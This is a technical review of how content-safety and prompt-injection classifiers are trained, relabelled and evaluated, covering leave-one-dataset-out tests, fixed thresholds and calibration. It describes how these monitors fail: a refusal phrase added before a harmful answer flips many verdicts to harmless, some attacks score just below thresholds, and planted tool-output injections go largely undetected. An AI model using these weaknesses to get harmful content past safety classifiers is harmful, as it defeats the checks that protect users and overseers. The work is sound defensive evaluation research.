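In *Protect*, Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025) of FutureAGI, a company that sells safety tools, combined public and private datasets under two labels, "passed" and "failed". They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to relabel the examples. It changed 20.9% of the labels on 48,218 texts, 9,738 from failed to passed and only 341 the other way. They say this is because many of the original labels relied on keywords and ignored context. They checked samples of the changes but report no error rate.

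If the published class sizes are final, Gemini overturned about 32% of the original failed labels and 2% of the passed ones, and the share of failed texts fell from 63% to 44%. The old labels may have been too strict, Gemini's too lenient, or both. The counts may also include changes that Gemini proposed but the developers did not adopt, because the results list 2,104 images changed from failed to passed, even though the stated rule for images was to keep every failed label.

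The 48,218 texts are the training and test sets combined, so Gemini relabelled the test data too. Protect was therefore trained on Gemini's labels and scored against them, an advantage that the classifiers it outperformed did not have. Avinash and colleagues left Gemini out of the comparison for this reason.

*SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a classifier for text and images and a more cautious way of reusing old labels:

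1. Map each dataset's categories to the new policy.
2. Have a model check every mapped label against the new definitions. Keep the labels it confirms and relabel the rest.
3. Set aside ambiguous examples, including those that may have switched between safe and unsafe.
4. Have several models label these examples. Keep an example only if each model is consistent with itself and with the others.
5. Check the accepted examples again. Discard any that fail on safe or unsafe, and send back those that fail only on the category.

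This procedure was over 90% accurate on a set of examples labelled by people at the company. *SingGuard* does not give the size of that set or the number of labels changed. Discarding examples on which models disagree, like filtering synthetic examples, also removes borderline requests, which are the ones a classifier most needs in its training data.

Liu and colleagues, also at Ant Group, kept some of the examples whose labels disagreed. They started with 1.92 million examples and compared one model's labels with the originals. Where the two differed, the model labelled the example three more times. Experts reviewed the unanimous changes, and examples with split votes received a third label, "borderline". This left 1.12 million examples, or 58%. The rules they describe remove only examples whose new labels the experts rejected, which would mean almost 800,000 rejections, so other filters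 probably removed many of the examples.

### Errors that models share

An obvious objection to all this is that relabelling with a model replaces the biases of many annotators with the bias of one model. Adding more models helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information as n correlated ones is

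effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation. With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, this gives 3.5, the figure that Hossain and colleagues report.

Unanimous labels are less reliable when the models' errors are correlated. If two models each mislabel 10% of examples and their errors are independent, they will agree on a wrong safe-or-unsafe label for 1% of examples. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, the share rises to 2.9% (0.1² + 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.9).

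*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or base architecture. Qwen3Guard's developers labelled data by a vote among several Qwen models, so their labels are particularly vulnerable to shared errors. However, the vote had an F1 score above 0.9 on examples labelled by people. Mo and colleagues chose models from three companies to reduce the problem. That should help, but Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

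One argument for relabelling a merged dataset with a single labeller is that the original labels are biased too, in ways that differ by source. A classifier trained on them could learn to be strict with requests that resemble Aegis and lenient with those that resemble ToxicChat. A single labeller applies roughly the same standard to every source. If that standard is somewhat too strict, the operator can compensate by adjusting the classifier's threshold, but this won't help if the labeller fails to recognise a whole kind of harm.

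People can also check the models' labels. For the test set in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), which concerns models that reason about images, three models voted on each example and three experts then audited every example, including those with unanimous votes. Auditing a random sample would take less work. If reviewers checked a random 500 of GuardZoo's 20,133 unanimous labels and found ten wrong, the estimated error rate would be 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 3.7%, or roughly 190 to 740 wrong labels in the whole group. Reviewers should not see the models' labels first, since they may be inclined to agree with them.

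A developer can also leave policy conflicts unresolved and give the classifier the policy along with the request, as *SingGuard* does. Its developers took labelled examples, edited the rules by adding exemptions or widening their scope, and relabelled the examples under each version. The same text could then appear as safe under one policy and unsafe under another. On a test with changing rules, SingGuard's slowest mode, which reasons through the rules before answering, was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for an existing general model.

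The objection is a good reason not to treat unanimity as proof that a label is right, but a weaker reason to keep the original labels, since nobody has shown that they contain fewer errors.

### When the source predicts the label

Even when every label is correct, an example's source can still be strongly linked to its class. Mo and colleagues trained classifiers on seven of GuardZoo's nine datasets, and the classifiers were less accurate on the other two, although all nine now followed the same policy.

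Fomin's collection shows how strong the link can be. After Fomin merged a set of 114 password attacks into the much larger Mosscap, it had 17 datasets and 105,034 examples. Consider a rule that never reads the text. It knows only which dataset an example came from and answers with the majority label of that dataset. If dataset d has n_d examples and a harmful share of h_d, the rule's accuracy is

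accuracy = Σ n_d × max(h_d, 1 − h_d) / Σ n_d

The calculation below is this reference's own arithmetic, using the sizes and harmful shares that Fomin lists:

| Dataset | Examples | Harmful | Rule's answer | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Six all-harmful datasets | 23,120 | 100% | Harmful | 23,120 |
| Five all-harmless datasets | 40,922 | 0% | Harmless | 40,922 |
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95.3% | Harmful | 14,295 |
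| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 90.5% | Harmful | 2,000 |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 49.7% | Harmless | 5,030 |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 40.0% | Harmless | 3,000 |
| Deepset | 546 | 37.2% | Harmless | 343 |
| SafeGuard | 8,236 | 30.3% | Harmless | 5,740 |
| Total | 105,034 | 46.7% | | 94,450 |

The rule is right on 94,450 of 105,034 examples, or 89.9%, compared with 53% for calling everything harmless. It makes no mistakes on the 11 single-class datasets, which supply 61% of the examples. It is almost as accurate on BIPIA, a set of prompt injections hidden in emails, code and tables.

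When the same rule scores each example by the harmful share of its dataset, it has an AUC of 0.974. Fomin's main classifier reached 0.996 when tested on new examples from the datasets it was trained on. That score should be compared with 0.974 rather than with 0.5, the AUC of random guessing, although the classifier may have learned more than the sources.

A classifier isn't given the dataset's name, so it can use the source to predict the label only if the text reveals the source. In Fomin's collection, the text usually does. A separate model identified the correct dataset 89% of the time from the main model's internal activations, and 96.6% of the time from features extracted from those activations. Among the 50 features with the most weight in one of the harm classifiers, Fomin counted 14 shortcuts and traced 11 of them to three datasets that contain only harmful examples.

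### Ways to weaken the link

The most direct remedy is to add the missing class to each source. This would mean collecting harmless messages to Mosscap's password-guarding assistant, such as a question about choosing a strong password, and finding harmful requests written in the same plain style as Dolly's everyday instructions. Existing datasets sometimes provide a partial match. For example, LLMail contains prompt injections in emails and Enron contains ordinary emails, though different people wrote them about different subjects.

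Balancing all 17 datasets would take about 84,000 new examples, four-fifths as many as the collection already has. If a language model writes them, whether a text is machine-written may come to predict its label within each source. The new examples also have to be similar enough to the originals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes pairing a request for how to make a bomb with one for how to make a cake. This stops a classifier from relying on the form of the sentence, but it can still use the topic to predict the label.

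Giving all sources a common format takes less work. Every Mosscap example in Fomin's collection has the same system prompt about a secret password, and every LLMail example has a subject line followed by a body. Either feature is enough to identify the source. But removing these features can damage the examples. Whether a request for the password is an attack depends on the instruction to protect it, so it is better to add that instruction to some harmless examples than to remove it. Formatting changes also don't remove differences in topic and style.

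Many developers cap the number of examples per source. Fomin limited most datasets, including Mosscap, to about 10,000 examples each. A cap keeps one dataset from dominating, but it does not weaken the link between source and label. With a cap of 1,000, Fomin's collection would lose 85% of its examples, and predicting labels from source alone would still be right 90% of the time.

Weights can balance the classes within a source that contains both. An example with label y in dataset d gets the weight

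w = n_d / (2 × n_d,y)

where n_d,y is the number of examples in d with that label. In BIPIA, each of the 705 harmless examples would count 10.6 times and each harmful one about half. The 15,000 examples would then have an effective sample size of only about 2,700, and a wrong label among the 705 would do ten times the damage. Discarding harmful examples until the classes were equal would leave just 1,410. In a single-class dataset, one of the two counts is zero, so no weight can balance it. In Fomin's own tests, neither reweighting nor class balancing improved accuracy on unseen datasets.

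The remaining option is to drop a source, which evidence from medicine suggests can sometimes help. *When More is Less* (2023) trained models on chest X-rays from four hospitals with different rates of disease. Adding a hospital could lead a model to associate the hospital with the diagnosis, lowering its accuracy on the combination of hospital and diagnosis where it performed worst. Discarding images to balance the rates often helped. But in some cases where adding a hospital had lowered accuracy, the balanced data still gave worse results than data from only one or two hospitals.

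The table compares these options for Fomin's collection, using the same arithmetic as before. The last column would be 50% if the source carried no information about the label.

| Change | Examples | Accuracy of the source rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 105,034 | 90% |
| Cap every dataset at 1,000 | 15,466 | 90% |
| Balance the six mixed datasets by weight | 105,034 | 80% |
| Drop the 11 single-class datasets | 40,992 | 74% |
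| Also drop BIPIA and WildJailbreak | 23,782 | 59% |
| Drop the 11 and balance the other six by weight | 40,992 | 50% |
| Add examples until every dataset is balanced | about 189,000 | 50% |

Dropping all the single-class datasets would also remove AdvBench and HarmBench, the only two that Fomin classes as direct harmful requests, and Mosscap, the only one devoted to password extraction. The classifier would lose 73% of its harmless examples, including nearly all the everyday instructions, so it would probably raise more false alarms on ordinary traffic. A developer could instead keep the small datasets that cover a harm found nowhere else, write matching harmless examples for those, and drop large ones that have a substitute.

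Relabelling should come before any of these changes. It can considerably alter how much of a source is labelled harmful, as it apparently did for Protect's texts, and weights calculated from the old labels would then be wrong.

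## Testing on sources the classifier has not seen

Balancing the labels within each source weakens the link between source and label, but a developer still has to find out how well the classifier works on text from new sources. To do this, the developer has to leave whole sources out of training and test on those, because a random test set drawn from the same collection contains text from the sources used in training.

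### Why a random split is too easy

A random split puts examples from every source into both the training and the test data, so a source that predicts the label in training also predicts it in testing. In Fomin's collection, the source predicts the label for about 90% of the examples. A new source may lack the features that identify the old ones, or may combine those features with different labels.

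A benchmark's official training and test sets have the same weakness. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, searched the published training data of PIGuard, a prompt-injection classifier, for material from BIPIA. The data contained 1,116 BIPIA inputs, including 65 of the 75 text attacks in the benchmark's training half, but no attacks from the test half. With the threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections built from test-half attacks and 97.9% across both halves. It caught 2.1% on AgentDojo, which plants injections in the data that an AI agent retrieves with its tools. BIPIA's two halves contain different attacks but insert them into the same kinds of email, table and code, so the test half closely resembled material PIGuard had trained on.

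### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) test works as follows:

1. Remove duplicates across the whole collection.
2. Set one dataset aside and train a new classifier on all the others.
3. Run this classifier on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been the test set once.

If f₋ᵢ is the classifier trained without dataset Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as recall, the result for that dataset is

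LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

The choice of M depends on the dataset. On an all-harmful dataset, accuracy equals recall, and on an all-harmless one, it equals 1 minus the false positive rate. An AUC requires both classes, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the rounds and calculated a single AUC. This AUC compares scores from different classifiers, so it can be low if they use different parts of the scale, even if each of them ranks its own test examples well.

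Fomin ran this test on 18 datasets, merged into 17, with linear probes on four language models. Each probe is a logistic regression trained on the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message. For comparison, he used five-fold cross-validation, which splits the collection at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap in points |
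|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points rather than 16.5, and rounding can't explain the discrepancy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of harmful-harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a factor of 22.

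Six of the datasets have official test sets, which allow a comparison for each dataset separately. These figures are for Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.5:

| Dataset | Accuracy, official test set | Accuracy, LODO | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
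| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different examples from each dataset, so the gaps are approximate. Deepset's official test set has only 116 examples, too few to distinguish a gap of 2.5 points from none. Jayavibhav and Qualifire contain both classes, so the large gaps also occur outside single-class datasets. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points on the five mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is 95% harmful.

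The classifier's false positive rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when Enron was left out of training, but this may be worse than a developer should expect in practice. Without Enron, most of the emails in the training data are attacks from LLMail and BIPIA, so the classifier could learn to treat emails as harmful. This is much less likely when it trains on the full collection, which includes Enron's benign emails. Fomin did not test this explanation.

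Detection rates also differed widely between similar datasets. The probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both consist mainly of direct harmful requests. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, it caught 98.9% with activations from Llama-3.1-8B and none with activations from Qwen-3.5-2B. Reading the activations a few tokens later raised the detection rate on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail from 71% to 29%. A developer therefore cannot assume that a classifier with a good average will work on a particular new source.

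### Measuring dependence on particular datasets

A dataset-identity test trains a second classifier to predict which dataset an example came from. Fomin's second classifier was 96.6% accurate, while guessing the largest dataset every time would be right about 14% of the time. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero.

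This shows that the source is easy to recognise, but not that the harm classifier uses it. Some datasets cover subjects found nowhere else, so a classifier could tell them apart by subject alone. To look for a closer connection, Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best predicted the dataset. Of the harm classifier's weight, 9.2% lay along these directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. The harm classifier thus relies on some of the same information that identifies the dataset, though most of its weight lies elsewhere.

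Coefficient retention measures how much a single feature depends on one dataset. Let wⱼ be the weight of feature j in the classifier trained on everything, and wⱼ(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. Its retention is the smallest ratio between the two:

rⱼ = minᵢ wⱼ(−i) / wⱼ

Suppose a collection consists of datasets A, B and C, and training gives three features these weights:

| Feature | All data | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
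|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Tells the model to ignore its rules | 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.90 |
| Asks for a password | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.15 |
| Has a subject line | 1.0 | −0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | −0.20 |

The first feature keeps at least 90% of its weight whichever dataset is left out. The password feature loses 85% of its weight without B. The subject line becomes a weak sign of harmlessness, rather than a sign of harm, when A is left out.

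Fomin classes a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 highest-weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B (28%) were shortcuts, compared with 44% for Gemma. The share for Llama would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 features occurred much more often in harmful texts than in harmless ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would not have revealed them as shortcuts.

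Low retention does not prove that a feature is a shortcut as defined here. If B is the only dataset with attempts to extract passwords, the password feature will lose its weight when B is removed, even though it is a sensible sign of an attack. Six of the 14 features depended on Mosscap's password attacks, so some of them may be legitimate. Removing a dataset can also shift weight between two features that usually occur together, with little effect on the classifier's predictions. Someone has to read examples of each low-retention feature before deciding whether it is a problem.

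Fomin also used retention to explain individual decisions. Multiplying each feature's contribution to a score by that feature's retention changed the 20 most important features for 98.1% of 1,000 examples. He did not ask people whether the new explanations were better.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven corrections, most of them standard methods for making a model work on new kinds of data:

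| Correction | What it changes | Effect on LODO accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---:|
| Domain-adversarial training | Penalises features from which a second model can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by dataset size | Makes every dataset count equally | −1.0 |
| Weighting by the square root of size | Reduces the influence of large datasets less strongly | −0.5 |
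| Weighting by attack category | Makes every category count equally | −0.8 |
| Balancing the classes | Gives harmful and harmless examples equal weight within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Removing shortcut features | Sets 22 low-retention features to zero | +0.7 |

He tested the last correction on Gemma and the others on Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on some datasets changed much more than the average did. Subspace projection raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions instead had almost no effect, so the projection had removed something the classifier needed.

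The composition of the collection probably explains much of this failure. Five of the datasets contain only harmless texts and six contain only harmful ones, so knowing whether a text is harmful narrows down which dataset it came from. A method that removes all information about the dataset would therefore have to remove even a feature that detects harm perfectly.

In a separate test on Llama, Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, and the average AUC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. He therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap. Other features may carry the same information as the 14, so removing the 14 could change little even if the classifier relied on shortcuts.

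The gap could also arise because a new dataset contains kinds of attack that are missing from the rest, or because its makers labelled borderline requests differently. Labelling differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Mo and colleagues found lower accuracy on unseen datasets even after relabelling everything under one policy.

Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that existing classifiers are unreliable. He has published his code, and the datasets are public, so others can check the results. A more serious limitation is that none of the data is a sample of current traffic to a deployed assistant. The harmless half consists mostly of old office emails and prompts collected for training language models.

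### New prompts and new benchmarks

Fomin trained his own classifiers, but evaluators can also test released classifiers on prompts written after their release. All ten classifiers in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones. However, about 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones. This difference alone would lower the accuracy of a classifier that rarely flags anything.

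The published accuracy for each class makes it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts each classifier caught in the two sets:

| Classifier | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
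| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |

The estimates assume that each classifier did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts overall. At worst, this makes the last column about seven points too low.

The drop in accuracy reflects worse performance on unseen prompts for the three classifiers that did best on public ones. Llama Guard 3's accuracy fell by 26 points, but nearly all of that drop comes from the different class mix, because it caught almost the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* suggests that a classifier with a small gap, such as Granite Guardian 3.2, may be a better choice for new attacks. However, Granite Guardian's gap was small because it did poorly on both sets. It correctly classified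 only half of the harmful prompts and two-thirds of the harmless ones.

Liu compared 15 released prompt-injection classifiers on BIPIA, AgentDojo and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Since τ-bench contains no attacks, he added instructions from InjecAgent to the names of products in the shop's database. The table shows the share of injections that five of the classifiers caught at a 1% false positive rate:

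| Classifier | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Sheltron | 57.2% | 20.1% | 95.2% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Prismor | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |

A classifier's rank on one benchmark did little to predict how many injections it would catch on another. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and averages 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench it was 0.28, not significantly different from zero. Rankings by false positive rate agreed more closely, with a τ of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. But false positive rates on ordinary prose did not predict those on agent outputs. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1.2% of business emails, 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo outputs and 66.9% of harmless τ-bench outputs.

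PIGuard's training data contained 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. When the instructions appeared in τ-bench product names, PIGuard caught 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of the others. Training on an attack's wording gave it no measurable advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. Horizon-Labs, which did best on both agent benchmarks, had trained on injections planted in documents and tool outputs. Liu searched five parts of its training data and found no attacks from the three test sets.

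These results suggest that the form of the training examples can matter more than the particular attacks in them. The evidence is limited because only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs had published enough about their training data for Liu to search it.

### Why thresholds do not transfer

Operators usually choose a threshold that limits the false positive rate to a fixed value, α. They set it at the score that a share α of the harmless calibration examples exceed. If harmless texts from another source score higher, a larger share of them will exceed the threshold.

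Suppose a classifier's raw scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. On the calibration source, harmless texts average −4 and harmful ones average 0, so a threshold of −1.67 gives a 1% false positive rate. The table applies the same threshold to sources where all scores are one point higher or lower:

| Source | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUC | False positive rate | Recall |
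|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibration source | −4 | 0 | 0.998 | 1.0% | 95% |
| Scores one point higher | −3 | 1 | 0.998 | 9.2% | over 99% |
| Scores one point lower | −5 | −1 | 0.998 | 0.04% | 75% |

The AUC stays the same because the scores of all texts, harmful and harmless, shift by the same amount. An operator who looked only at the AUC would not notice the ninefold rise in false alarms or the fivefold rise in missed attacks.

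Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured this effect with five jailbreak detectors on each of four language models. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 instructions from Dolly, then applied them to harmless requests from real chatbot users. The detector based on manifold trajectories flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the ToxicChat requests, depending on the language model. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model had false positive rates above 5%. With only 200 calibration examples, chance could produce rates of up to about 9%, but most of the combinations exceeded that.

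Choosing the threshold on real requests reduced false alarms but also lowered recall considerably. With the Dolly threshold, a linear probe on Llama-2 caught an average of 95.4% of attacks across 12 jailbreak families, but this depended on flagging 19.8% of harmless ToxicChat requests, a higher rate than the operator had intended. With a threshold chosen on ToxicChat, the probe flagged 4.0% of harmless requests and caught an average of 70.5% of attacks.

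A small change in the threshold can also decide whether a whole family of attacks gets through. On Llama-2, the manifold-trajectory detector had an AUC of 0.942 for a family of jailbreaks with optimised suffixes. It caught 11.4% of them at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the threshold that gave the 5.4% rate. On Llama-3, the same detector caught only 0.2% of this family. Tehabsim and colleagues then replaced 200 of its 800 harmful reference examples with similar jailbreaks. With this change, it caught the whole family, but its average recall on the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. A developer who adds examples to fix one gap therefore needs to repeat the test on every other group.

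Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set the thresholds of released prompt-injection classifiers at a 1% false positive rate on Deepset and kept them fixed for other data. Results for two of the classifiers were:

| Test data | ProtectAI v2, attacks missed | ProtectAI v2, false positives | Prompt Guard 2 (86M), attacks missed | Prompt Guard 2 (86M), false positives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Deepset | 54.8% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 1.0% |
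| Jailbreak prompts | 13.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 16.6% |
| Scams and misinformation planted in documents | 65.0% | 39.7% | 21.7% | 14.5% |
| Harmless-looking instructions planted in documents | 69.3% | 39.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% |

Resetting the threshold helps only if the scores still separate the classes. On the harmless-looking instructions in the last row, such as an order to answer in emoji, ProtectAI v2 had an AUC of 0.42, slightly worse than chance. With its threshold reset for 1% false positives on the same documents, it missed 99.3% of the attacks, so it needs better training data for them. Biswas also prompted a general language model to detect injections in each text. Its AUC on these attacks was 0.909, but at the fixed threshold it missed 80.5% of them and flagged only 0.1% of the harmless documents. This model may need only a new threshold, since a lower one would catch more attacks while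 staying within the 1% target.

A related problem is whether operators can read the scores as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 20% of the texts that it scores at about 0.2 are harmful. The usual measure sorts the scores into bins and averages the differences between the mean score and the actual share of harmful texts:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean score in bin b − harmful share in bin b|

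On the test set of planted scams and misinformation, which had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, Prompt Guard 2 had a calibration error of only 0.062 overall but 0.907 on the attacks alone. A classifier that scored every text at zero would have an error of 60/838, or 0.072, on the full set and 1.0 on the attacks. If only 0.5% of the texts were attacks, its overall error would be 0.005. A classifier can therefore have a low calibration error and still miss every attack. The attack-only error also has a drawback, because even a perfectly calibrated classifier has a positive error on attacks unless it scores every attack at 1. Recall at the chosen threshold is easier to interpret.

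Biswas also found that missed attacks scored very close to zero, partly because of the thresholds. Prompt Guard 2's threshold was 0.004, so any attack it missed had to score below that. If an operator sends only requests with middling scores for human review, reviewers will never see these attacks.

In Fomin's LODO test, the threshold with the highest F1 score also varied, from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. Some of this range reflects the share of harmful examples in each source rather than differences in the classifier's scores. BIPIA is 95.3% harmful, so flagging everything in it gives an F1 score of 97.6%, and a very low threshold is almost certain to look best. Comparing thresholds that give the same false positive rate on each source would avoid this problem.

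### Choosing what to hold out

The dataset is only one of the fields in a provenance record that a developer can use to form groups:

| Group to hold out | What the test estimates | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Performance on a new collection | Hold out datasets with common origins together |
| Generator | Performance on text from another language model | Include everything the model wrote or rewrote, in both classes |
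| Author | Performance on other people's wording | Keep all of one person's accounts and templates together |
| Language | Performance in a language missing from training | Remove the originals of translated test examples as well |
| Period | Performance on later requests | Train only on earlier examples |

The precautions can change the results considerably. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together instead of one at a time, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Holding out only one had left the other, a similar dataset, in training. Duplicates also inflate accuracy if they aren't removed. About 10.5% of his examples, all harmless prompts, had exact copies in another dataset, so some of the harmless test examples in each LODO round were probably also in the training data.

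In each round, the developer should choose the threshold without using the group held out. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, applied one threshold to all 16 benchmarks on which they tested their own detector, instead of choosing the best threshold for each. They selected it by cross-validation on those benchmarks, so it still benefited from data like the test data. A stricter procedure would have these steps:

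1. Choose a group and put half of its examples aside for testing.
2. Train one classifier without the group and another with the remaining half of it.
3. Set each classifier's threshold for the intended false positive rate, using harmless examples from the other groups that neither classifier trained on.
4. Run both classifiers on the test half and compare them.
5. Repeat for every group, then for the other kinds of group in the table.

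The developer tests both classifiers on the same examples, which avoids the mismatch in Fomin's comparison. For each group, the developer should report the number of harmful and harmless examples, recall and the false positive rate at the fixed threshold, and the AUC if the group has both classes. The example of Granite Guardian 3.2 shows that the actual rates matter as well as the gap.

The confidence interval for an average should reflect the number of groups, such as datasets, as well as the number of examples. For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915 for the pooled AUC. This interval is narrow because it treats 105,034 examples as independent. The examples came from only 17 datasets, and the probe's accuracy per dataset ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%, with a mean of 80.6% and a standard deviation of 16.4 points. If these datasets were a random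 sample of possible datasets, the 95% interval would be about 72% to 89% for mean accuracy and about 45% to 100% for accuracy on one further dataset.

The datasets are not a random sample, so even these intervals are only a rough guide. LODO can't measure performance on a kind of harm that none of the datasets contains, and if they all share a labelling mistake, a classifier that repeats it will be scored as correct. LODO also uses fixed texts, whereas users can reword a request after a refusal. To estimate error rates on a particular service, the developer needs a labelled sample of that service's traffic.

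LODO results also become less trustworthy if the developer uses them to choose between designs. For each language model other than Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin chose which layer's activations to read by comparing LODO accuracy, which probably makes the accuracy reported for those models slightly too high. A developer who compares many designs by LODO should keep at least one dataset out of all the comparisons and test only the final classifier on it.

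## Checking whether the classifier relies on particular words

A leave-one-dataset-out test can show that a classifier does worse on new sources, but not which features of the text mislead it. A developer who suspects a particular word or phrase can test it by editing texts and seeing whether the verdicts change. Researchers have found this way that some classifiers pass harmful answers that contain a refusal, and some block harmless requests that contain an alarming word.

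### Controlled edits

A controlled edit changes one feature of a text and leaves it as harmful or harmless as before. If the verdict changes, the classifier has responded to something that should not matter. Almost any edit can disturb a classifier slightly, so the developer also needs a neutral edit of similar size:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Should I check the warning light on my toaster? |
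| Edit under test | Should I ignore the warning light on my toaster? |
| Neutral edit | Should I photograph the warning light on my toaster? |

The test has four steps:

1. Collect labelled texts from each source and language that the classifier will handle.
2. Make both edits to every text. Have someone who cannot see the verdicts confirm that the label still applies.
3. Run all three versions at the threshold used in deployment, and count the changed verdicts in each direction.
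4. Subtract the share that changed under the neutral edit from the share that changed under the edit under test.

Suppose that among 200 harmless requests, the tested word changes the verdict on 30 and the neutral word changes it on six, including four where both do. The difference is 15% − 3%, or 12 percentage points. The tested word alone changes 26 verdicts, and the neutral word alone changes two. If the two edits were equally disruptive, each of these 28 requests would be equally likely to fall in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in a million.

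It helps to record the scores as well as the verdicts. A request that scores just below the threshold may cross it after a trivial edit, while the score of a request far below it can change a lot without changing the verdict.

### Refusal phrases in harmful answers

A refusal usually means that an answer is harmless, but a text can decline a request and then fulfil it anyway. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine classifiers on answers of this kind. They took 282 harmful answers from WildGuardTest and put a short refusal in front of each, leaving the rest unchanged. They tried three refusal phrases and, for comparison, three other sentences, one of them an irrelevant fact about a capital city. The table shows the share of harmful answers for which at least one of the three additions changed the verdict from harmful to harmless:

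| Classifier | Training data | Refusal phrases | Neutral sentences |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not disclosed | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not disclosed | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not disclosed | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not disclosed | 6.03% | 3.90% |
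| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis 2.0 | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Derived from Aegis 2.0 | 4.93% | 3.55% |

These percentages understate the effect on WildGuard, because they include harmful answers that it missed even without a refusal. It caught 67.4% of the answers before refusals were added, so the refusals reversed about 56% of its correct verdicts. A single phrase was enough to cause all of these changes. For the two classifiers trained on Aegis 2.0 data, refusals changed only slightly more verdicts than neutral sentences did, so most of those changes probably reflect a general sensitivity to added text.

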